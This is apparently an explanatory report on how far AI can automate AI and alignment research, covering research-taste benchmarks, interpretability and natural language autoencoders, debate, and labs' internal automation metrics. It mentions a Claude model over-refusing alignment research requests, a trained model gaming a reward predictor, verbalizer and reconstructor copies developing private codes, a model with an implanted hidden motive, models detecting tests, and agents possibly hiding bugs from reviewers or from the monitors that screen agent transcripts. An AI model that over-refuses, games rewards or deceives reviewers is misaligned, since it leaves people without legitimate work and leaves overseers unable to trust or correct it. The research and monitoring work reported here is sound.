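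Citation growth also depends on who wrote a paper and how early it appeared, and the developers suspect that it is a flawed proxy. They left out papers with fewer than 20 citations, so the test contains few real failures. They concluded only that the models do not have superhuman taste. No people took the test, so it can't show whether the models are worse than researchers.

### Taste as an ordinary skill

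Anthropic considers it possible that taste is a skill models lack for a while and then acquire, as they have many others. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny, which models also used to do badly.

The best evidence for this view comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which separated taste from coding. The model under test described experiments in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The eight unpublished tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts, and each attempt had 40 hours on one processor. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best expert attempt set the standard.

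Jaffe and Sherburn defined taste as the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. A model that needs 20 hours where the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and an attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the expert's have improved more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months, so the recent acceleration is in how quickly models match the expert rather than in how high they finally score.

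Direct training also seems to help. GPT-4.1's accuracy at predicting results rose from near chance to 77% after it trained on a few thousand examples. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to propose changes to the training of other language models. On new tasks, its proposals produced more than twice the average gain of GPT-6 Sol's. The advantage was smaller when GPT-6 Sol could read 300 earlier results, and the trained model then won only 52% of direct comparisons on standard language models.

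### Taste as a product of slow feedback

The opposing view is that taste comes from seeing how projects turn out, and that training can't easily supply enough of this feedback because it is slow and sparse. Lin and colleagues calculated that ordinary reinforcement learning would have cost more than $16 million. It would have required results for 25,600 proposals, each taking 45 processor-hours for a model of fewer than half a billion parameters, or about 1.15 million processor-hours in total.

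Lin and colleagues avoided running most of the experiments by having another language model predict the results and using its predictions as the reward. But the model in training learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated. Without new experimental results, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. They largely prevented this by regularly running some of the highest-rated proposals and giving the predictor the results. That is practical when an experiment takes a day or two of processor time, but it would be much harder for a research program whose value only becomes clear after a year.

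TasteVal also gives this view some support. Scoring a submission usually took less than ten minutes, so the models had the quick feedback that much research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see the score when they worked. Still, the result suggests that models do well on these tasks partly because the work is easy to check.

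The models also had weaknesses that a quick score can miss. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to chance. It also rarely abandoned an idea partway through an experiment, which is a smaller version of the failure to backtrack in the shadow evaluations.

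Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions by models and found no newly invented component in any of them. The experts' submissions didn't contain one either, so this result may reflect the tasks more than the models.

There is strong evidence that taste is an ordinary skill when it means choosing the next experiment on a fixed problem with a quick score. The evidence doesn't yet extend to choosing the problem. TasteVal doesn't test that choice, and *TASTE* covers it only through expert opinion. Sparse feedback can't rule out learning taste, since people develop it from a fairly small number of projects. But people also learn from colleagues' failures, which seldom appear in the published papers that models train on. A laboratory could train models on its own records of failed experiments, though these cover only the ideas that somebody decided to try.

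## Alignment work without a score: concepts, interpretability and debate

Records of failed experiments help little with questions that no experiment can settle in time. For example, a laboratory may want to know whether a training method that keeps today's models honest will also work on a far more capable model. The laboratory can't test that model before building it, and by then a wrong answer may already have done harm. Other alignment questions have the same problem. People have to decide what counts as aligned behavior before they can write a test for it, and then judge whether the results are enough to trust the model.

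### Empirical and conceptual research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research improves a clear measure, such as a model's error in predicting text. In normal science, researchers also ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but new data or mathematical checks limit the possible answers. Conceptual research lacks such checks at the time researchers need to judge it, so they can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates. He thinks people have a weak record of reaching agreement on such subjects.

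Whether research counts as conceptual depends on which checks are available, not on how hard the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

Alignment research includes all three kinds. An agent that retrains a model to be less sycophantic is improving a number. Training a model to write insecure code, and finding that it then misbehaves in other ways, is normal science. Conceptual alignment research includes defining what an agent is, working out how a model might come to deceive its developers, and writing a *safety case*, an argument that a system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical work, because experiments on models run at computer speed and are often cheap. He worries most about the conceptual work, although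 in 2025 he already thought frontier models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

The boundary can shift. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later, was a purely conceptual topic until models became capable enough to test some of the claims about it. Conceptual mistakes also occur within normal science. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* found very different published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signaling chemicals. The commenter attributed the difference to a false assumption behind one measurement, which someone who only collected more data could easily have missed.

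### Four categories of alignment work

David Africa, who later graded the Personas paper, makes separate forecasts for different kinds of alignment work in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). He thinks work is easier to automate when requests are clear, results are easy to check, feedback is fast, there is plenty of training data on similar work, and the task draws on few fields of knowledge. He groups tasks that tend to share these properties into four categories.

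| Category | Example from alignment | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified technical execution | Running a set of standard tests on a new model | Nearly full automation within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Agents handle open-ended empirical work by mid-2027, if time horizons keep doubling every 129 days or so |
| Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Roughly a twofold improvement, with no sudden change within 18 months |
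| Conceptual and strategic judgment | Deciding how far mixed evidence justifies trusting a model | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa believes formalization delays most alignment research programs. A model can suggest twenty definitions of deceptive alignment, but a person still has to recognize which one captures the original worry. He admits the quantitative evidence for this is thin. His 18-month period doesn't end until September 2027.

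In these terms, the people who built the benchmarks did the formalization, and Anthropic's automated researchers then did open-ended technical work in August. Africa says his forecast could be upset by a tool that quickly derives testable predictions from a proposed definition, because it would give formalization a feedback loop like that of ordinary technical work.

### Why a complete account of a model is difficult

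Interpretability researchers try to make sense of activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as the model processes text. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to break a model's computation into understandable parts and describe how they combine to produce its behavior. In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. The team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

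One difficulty is identifying a network's parts. Neurons, its basic units, are the obvious candidates, but many of them seemed to represent several unrelated concepts. A famous neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead.

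*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the damage from inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer of a language model. The language model then usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a mechanism across layers would require several sparse autoencoders, which could increase the damage. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that researchers didn't know how to evaluate the quality of a sparse autoencoder.

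Researchers also disagree about what a complete account would contain. A *circuit* is roughly a group of connected units that performs one function, but *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that nobody has a satisfactory way to tell where one circuit ends and another begins. Until researchers agree on those boundaries, they can't score an agent on finding circuits.

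Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. He argues that much of the field, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition, and that the image model's last layer looked impossible to interpret mainly because of design problems in the model and weak research tools. With ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

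Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in language models are also predictable and easy to describe briefly. According to a summary by testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its error by only 2.9%. Testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether these techniques apply to models whose designs are secret.

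The results for safety work are mixed so far. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but can help an auditor find hidden behaviors. A description of every neuron would still not explain how millions of them jointly produce a decision. If Cammarata is right, researchers could at least study the model itself instead of an imperfect copy.

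### Translating activations into text

One reason text translation has advanced faster is that researchers found a way to score it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method in May. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works as follows:

1. Researchers run text through the model they want to study and record an activation, *h*.
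2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns *h* into a description in ordinary English.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, *ĥ*.
4. A program calculates the mean squared error, the average of (*h* − *ĥ*)² over all the numbers in the list. Training adjusts both copies to make this error smaller.

A program can score any number of descriptions because nobody needs to know what an activation means. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says the penalty is meant to prevent descriptions that the reconstructor can use but a person can't understand.

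The descriptions have been useful. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs, even without access to the training data used to implant the motive, and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. NLAs also indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

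Such tools matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps.

However, the score doesn't measure whether a description is true. One NLA described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't there. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

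*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early NLA by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers extracted information from the same activations more accurately. A description can identify an activation without explaining it well. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that in an artificial setting where researchers knew the exact truth, the two copies developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording.

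Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests with known answers to check how far this score can be trusted. In one test, a small model answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right answer on the first 30 and a wrong answer on the last. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square to see whether its answer changed, then checked whether the NLA's description revealed the square's influence. Another test asked whether descriptions of a model's activations revealed when a book was written.

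Every test score rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the scores for dating books and for revealing the steps behind a math answer fell. This may be because a verbalizer can help the reconstructor by repeating the original text, which is no use to an auditor.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. A short final phase of this training made the descriptions more accurate, but longer training made them vague and heavily hedged. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports more success with a different training signal, which kept the descriptions useful while slowing the growth of unsupported details.

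Researchers working on text translation gave an unscored problem a score and made rapid progress, but they still had to work out when the score stopped measuring what they wanted. That would have been difficult without the separate tests.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier, shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems and empirical measures of progress (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). A commenter on the paper objected that it is nearly impossible to know in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. If so, a field that chooses its work by such measures could neglect some of its most valuable research, and agents that need a score could make this worse.

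### Debate between models

Someone who can't answer a question may still be able to judge an argument about it. In debate, two models argue opposite sides, and a person, or a model trained to imitate a person, decides which is right. If the model defending the false answer makes a bad argument, its opponent has a reason to point out the flaw. Debate might therefore let people check research they could not evaluate alone.

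According to Africa, Google DeepMind's work on debate went slowly even though strong teams with access to automation worked on it. His account is only a few lines long, but he names several obstacles that were hard to anticipate. One was that judges deciding a debate together as a jury tended to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. If nine judges make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and with enough judges it is almost never wrong. But if all the judges reach the same verdict on half of the questions, the majority of nine is right only about 80% of the time, and adding more judges can't raise that above 85%. A designer might expect to fix unreliable verdicts by adding judges, and would discover this limit only by measuring how often the judges are wrong on the same questions.

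Researchers also needed datasets and benchmarks before they could improve debate step by step. Training the debaters is difficult because a debate has many turns and each one changes what can follow. The only reward may be a final verdict, which may be wrong.

Parts of this program can be scored. Carlsmith suggests asking one model to argue for a true answer and another for a false one, then checking whether a judge with no prior knowledge of the subject picks the true answer. Researchers could measure how much the debate raises the judge's accuracy, and agents could try many debate formats to raise it further. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether those people can find them with AI help. Or they could test whether physicists outside string theory can use a model to reproduce recent string theory results that were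 not in its training data.

Debate may still fail on questions whose answers nobody knows. Carlsmith doubts that even a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory by listening to models debate it. Researchers can test whether a method that works on easy questions also works on harder ones, but at some point they have to extrapolate. One of the April weak-to-strong methods failed to carry over even from math to code.

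### The argument that conceptual work resists automation

The case for expecting conceptual alignment work to resist automation has four premises:

1. Nobody has the correct answer when the work needs grading.
2. Experts disagree about which work is good, so their opinions are a poor substitute for the answer.
3. Mistakes can stay hidden until they do harm.
4. Many agents may make the same mistake, so adding agents or reviewers doesn't solve the problem.

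If all four are true, developers can neither train agents to do the work well nor tell whether they have succeeded.

The lack of correct answers is the easiest premise to weaken, because researchers can sometimes create or find answers. Besides planting mistakes, Carlsmith suggests asking models to forecast events that happened after their training data ends, so that researchers can grade the forecasts immediately. A simulated society could provide correct answers for a simple version of a policy debate. Deciding whether such a test resembles the real problem would still take judgment, which Africa expects AI to be slow to take over. But one good decision about a test can support thousands of experiments, as the benchmarks for the ten alignment failures did.

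Experts do disagree, as the safety researchers' first ratings for the *TASTE* benchmark showed. But if people can't recognize good conceptual work, they can't solve alignment without AI either. Carlsmith also notes that agents need only match the best human researchers, and that philosophers agree more about which papers are good than about which conclusions are true.

He sees a limit to this reply, because people usually have reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do good research, whereas an agent may have learned to produce whatever reviewers approve of. A reviewer who judges people's work reliably might therefore misjudge an agent's.

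Hidden mistakes are a greater danger in alignment than in capabilities research. If a flawed idea ruins a training run, the team can usually try again, but a flawed safety case may go unnoticed until the model causes serious harm. The usual reply is that checking work can be easier than producing it. A reader can follow a proof they couldn't have written, and once a critic points out that a safety case relies on a test the model could recognize as a test, others can quickly confirm the problem.

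This reply works best when a reviewer can point to a specific flaw. A reviewer can examine every danger on an agent's list, but confirming that the list is complete may take as much knowledge as writing it. Africa reports a view from Google DeepMind that evaluating alignment may be fundamentally harder than alignment itself. Deception would make checking harder still. Carlsmith compares it to reviewing an employee's code, where a check that catches honest mistakes may miss a bug the employee is trying to hide. Better evidence of what a model was trying to do would help, which is one reason the accuracy of NLAs matters.

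Thousands of agents may be copies of one model, so they are likely to share mistakes. As a small example, Africa notes that Claude refuses too many requests for help with alignment research. He takes this as a sign of blind spots that people could miss if they looked only at experimental results. If every copy refuses to work on the same topics, running more copies won't get that work done.

People share mistakes too. If Cammarata is right about superposition, much of a research field misread the same evidence for years. But human researchers differ in training and temperament, so somebody may eventually disagree. Copies of one model probably differ less. Using models from several companies may not help enough, since nearly all the models in Prime Intellect's August trial produced similar ideas. A better remedy is to combine different kinds of evidence, as Anthropic does when it checks an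 NLA's findings by another method. Planting flaws could also show how often reviewing agents miss the same flaws, though only for the kinds somebody thought to plant.

How much these problems matter depends partly on how much conceptual work alignment requires. Carlsmith expects building a safe superintelligence to require a lot of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can first build AI that does alignment research as well as the best humans, mainly through empirical work. Large amounts of automated empirical research could then test and improve debate, interpretability and other ways of checking conceptual work.

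Africa describes a more optimistic view, that people could verify a safety case by combining independent lines of evidence, with little need for broader strategic judgment. He considers this an important point of disagreement, because if the view is wrong, that judgment is unavoidable. Even if it is right, someone would have to show that the lines of evidence are independent, which would be difficult if copies of one model had produced them all.

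## Inside the laboratories: how much research work AI leads

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from tasks chosen for tests. AI companies also keep records of the work their employees give to agents every day, and in 2026 they began publishing figures from these records. The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, released on September 17. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 to estimate how much of the company's AI R&D Claude does.

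### The R&D Automation Index

The index's roughly 15,000 tasks came from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. Anthropic arranged the tasks in a hierarchy of 542 categories. According to IT之家, Claude then investigated how people carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

The results depend mostly on the distinction between level 3 ("collaborates") and level 4 ("leads"). At level 3, a person still makes the decisions and puts the pieces together, while at level 4 Claude does most of a task from a general request. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the risk that AI moves from collaborating to leading by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But a task can be rated level 4 without Claude making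 such decisions, because a person may have chosen the direction before making the request.

Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work measured reached level 5.

A share of this kind can grow much faster than the ability behind it. Suppose in February a quarter of the tasks needed a person only to put the last few pieces together. A modest gain in reliability could move all of them to level 4 within months.

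The mix of work may also be changing. The task list comes from July, when staff already had capable agents and could take on jobs they would once have skipped. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Jobs like this can raise the AI-led share without replacing work people used to do.

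The 26% figure also doesn't show how important the AI-led work is. If every category counted equally, tidying charts would matter as much as choosing the next model's architecture. Some evidence on importance comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. According to Globaia, a website that summarized the findings, METR concluded that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. It also concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This fits the absence of level 5 ratings, but it doesn't show whether Claude leads some of that important work under supervision.

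### Claude as the judge of Claude

Claude both gathered the evidence for the ratings and assigned them. A separate copy served as the judge, so neither copy judged its own account, but the two probably share tendencies. Epoch AI found in November that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A judge with that preference might give Claude too much credit for joint work.

The records could bias the ratings in the same direction. An agent's session leaves a full transcript, but a researcher may leave no record of the decisions that separate level 3 from level 4, such as choosing over lunch which result to trust.

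Even a small bias would matter, since about 64% of the work is at level 3. If the judge wrongly promoted one in ten of the tasks that belong there, and made no mistakes in the other direction, about 7 of the 26 percentage points would be spurious. The AI-led share has probably still risen a lot since February, though its current size is less certain. A judge that readily promoted level 3 tasks should have rated more than 1% of the work as AI-led in February too, unless Claude was collaborating on very little at the time.

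Park (2026) writes in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary for Korean software developers, that an outside check would need a method that all companies share, and a third party or another company's model to test the model acting as judge. The simplest test would be for people to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organizations and give them about as much access to internal data as its own risk assessment teams have.

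### Code and coding sessions

By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. This is a fairly objective measure of who writes the code, but not of who decides what it should do. Code counts toward Claude's share whether an engineer dictated every detail of the change or asked for the result in a single sentence.

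In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, which depends on how useful the extra code is. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have one less reason to pad their code. Many employees, though not all, also think that Claude's code, which was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025, is now about as good.

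The success rate of coding sessions is a closer measure of what Claude can do by itself. Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, and a Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

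These problems are less open than the research questions in the shadow evaluations. In Anthropic's example, the upgrade that crashed its training jobs, a fix was easy to confirm. The measure also misses mistakes that neither the user nor the judge noticed. Claude's success rate depends on what employees choose to delegate, too. It will rise if they learn which problems suit Claude, even if the model stays the same, and it will understate Claude's improvement if they start trusting it with harder problems.

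### Staff estimates of their own uplift

*Uplift* is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams to estimate their own uplift with Mythos Preview. The median answer was about 4x. Anthropic finds a large gain plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Survey respondents may answer a different question from the one that matters. Between February and April, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become to them, their team or their leadership (value).

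Suppose a researcher spends a 40-hour week on analyses. With AI, she finishes the same analyses in 20 hours and uses the other 20 to build interactive dashboards that would have taken her 100 hours by hand. Her week's output would have taken 140 hours without AI, a speed gain of 3.5x. But if the dashboards are only as useful to the project as another 10 hours of analysis by hand, the value of her work has risen by a factor of 1.25.

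METR's respondents reported a median speed gain of 3x and a median value gain of between 1.4x and 2x, depending on how the question was worded. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff also think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would inflate their answers. If the ratio of value gain to speed gain were the same at Anthropic, a 4x speed gain would mean a value gain of roughly 1.9x to 2.7x. This estimate is rough because METR's respondents were mostly academics, engineers and founders elsewhere, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

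People also misjudge how AI affects their working speed. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, 16 software developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people. AI tools have improved so much since the experiment that the size of the error may have changed, but the result is a good reason not to treat a confident estimate as a measurement.

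The larger survey contained similar warning signs. Two questions that should have produced matching answers did not. Seven respondents reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more measures of value. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the earlier experiment may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to overcorrect.

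A staff survey can mislead in the other direction too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used one to help argue that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, partly because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small survey. The surveys in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents.

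METR also objected more broadly that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could automate all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed that the risk was low because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR recommends that future surveys ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Managers might be less likely to confuse how busy people were with how useful their work was, but they would still have to guess what their teams could have done without AI.

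### Human review as a limit

If engineers produce eight times as much code, somebody has to review eight times as much or review it less carefully. Anthropic warned that human review would become the bottleneck if people couldn't keep up with Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened and cites Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process leaves the next slowest part limiting the whole.

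Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two to review. If Claude cuts the writing to half an hour, the whole job takes 2.5 hours instead of eight, so it goes about three times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the two hours of review would limit the speedup to four times.

Anthropic has also partly automated code review. A Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase. When the company tested it on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs, so the tool is clearly useful. But a test limited to such bugs can't show how often Claude would miss bugs that people normally catch. A company would need to know that before removing the human reviewer.

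People also have to watch what the agents do. About 30,000 agents were active at once in August on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform alone, Park reports. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person, according to IT之家. People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and AI handles the rest.

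Anthropic's employment study of October 2026 likewise identified human attention as the limit on what agents produced. Working longer hours might not remove that limit, because people also need to understand the work they approve. One employee told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, they realize they no longer know what they have been doing.

A reliable score reduces the need for human review. When an agent tries to speed up a training program, a timer and correctness checks can reject failed attempts without anyone reading them. But a person has to read an agent's argument about why a model misbehaved. Human review is therefore likely to slow unscored tasks most, even when agents can do much of the work.

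### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

In late 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On September 6, 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had met this goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

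OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and their use is growing faster than that of the company's other teams. The researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments. The agents take on more complex tasks than before and succeed more often. OpenAI cautions that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

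OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train Luna. This is better evidence of practical use than a benchmark score, but "helped" could mean anything from writing scripts to choosing the training data.

Later data from OpenAI and Google make the agents look much less capable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared popular forecasts with the companies' figures for their models' time horizon, the length of internal tasks the models complete 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmarks puts the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

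A 12-minute horizon is compatible with the claim about an intern that can do several days' work. OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks, and a system meets it if it can do some long ones. The internal horizon covers work as it actually arises, with its vague requests and missing context, and counts only task lengths at which the model succeeds at least four times out of five. A model could therefore finish some three-day projects and still fail more than a fifth of 15-minute requests.

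An 80% standard is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a quarter of requests were impossible or too vague to satisfy, no model could meet the standard at any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. The internal figures are still a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of project that a laboratory can hand over. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

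Google has also reported that AI generates 50% of its new code, according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 80%, because it covers all of Google, where most engineers don't develop AI models. Google DeepMind's results with AlphaEvolve, such as a faster kernel for training Gemini, are narrower but easier to interpret, because they show what the system changed and how much time it saved.

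### What remains undisclosed

The three companies' headline figures can't be ranked because Anthropic reports a share of work at a given level, OpenAI a milestone it defined itself, and Google a share of code. Anthropic published its methods partly so that other companies could use them, but they are not required to. Evidence about the automation of AI R&D still comes almost entirely from what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

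Some of the most useful evidence is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study its internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. Readers can see METR's main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it was and wasn't free to discuss, but they can't check how the evidence led to the conclusions. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and argues that Anthropic should publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

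Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, though, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but, unlike Anthropic, thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

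On other questions, the companies may not have good data themselves. Chan and colleagues found little evidence on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI, or on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do. They recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of people. Companies could report commercially sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and governments could publish industry-wide totals.

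## Which features of a task predict success

AI companies' records show how much research work AI leads, but not why it leads some tasks and fails at others. Tests are more useful for explaining the difference because they vary in the five properties that could make a task easier to hand over to AI. The ratings below are rough, and a few could reasonably go the other way.

| Case | Splits into parts | Clear request | Easy to check | Quick, cheap feedback | Predictable path | Outcome |
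|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training-speed test | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Code up to about 70 times faster |
| Compiler for an unfamiliar language | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 85% of complex tests, short of the 90% bar |
| Speedrun, known ideas allowed | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Small gains, some beyond the human record |
| Speedrun, new ideas only | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No improvement |
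| InnovationEval | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | 15% of the human method's gains |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 97% of the gap on the main task, uneven elsewhere |
| Ten alignment failures | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | 26% to 96% of the gap closed |
| Choosing experiments (*TasteVal*) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Less than half the expert's computing time |
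| Anthropic's crashing training jobs | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Cause found in about two hours |
| Epoch AI's staff work | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Best model at 82%, no task at employee level |
| Shadow evaluations | No | Partly | No | No | No | Both papers rejected |

In the two cases without an easy check, no agent met the standard people had set. That fits the view that AI takes over checkable work first. But agents also fell short on three easily checked tasks: the compiler, the speedrun with a novelty rule, and InnovationEval. An easy check therefore looks more like a necessary condition for success than a sufficient one.

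Predictability explains success less well than checkability does. Five of the checkable tasks had no predictable path, and agents did well on three of them. The other two, InnovationEval and the speedrun with a novelty rule, required an invention. Perhaps agents can work through unfamiliar problems but can't produce new ideas. The need for new ideas would then be a third explanation, alongside checkability and predictability.

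The table has no task that combines a predictable path with no easy check, such as counting deceptive conversations. Such a task would best distinguish between the two original explanations. Some figures from OpenAI come closer to this combination. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its agents succeed without human help at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involve writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users.

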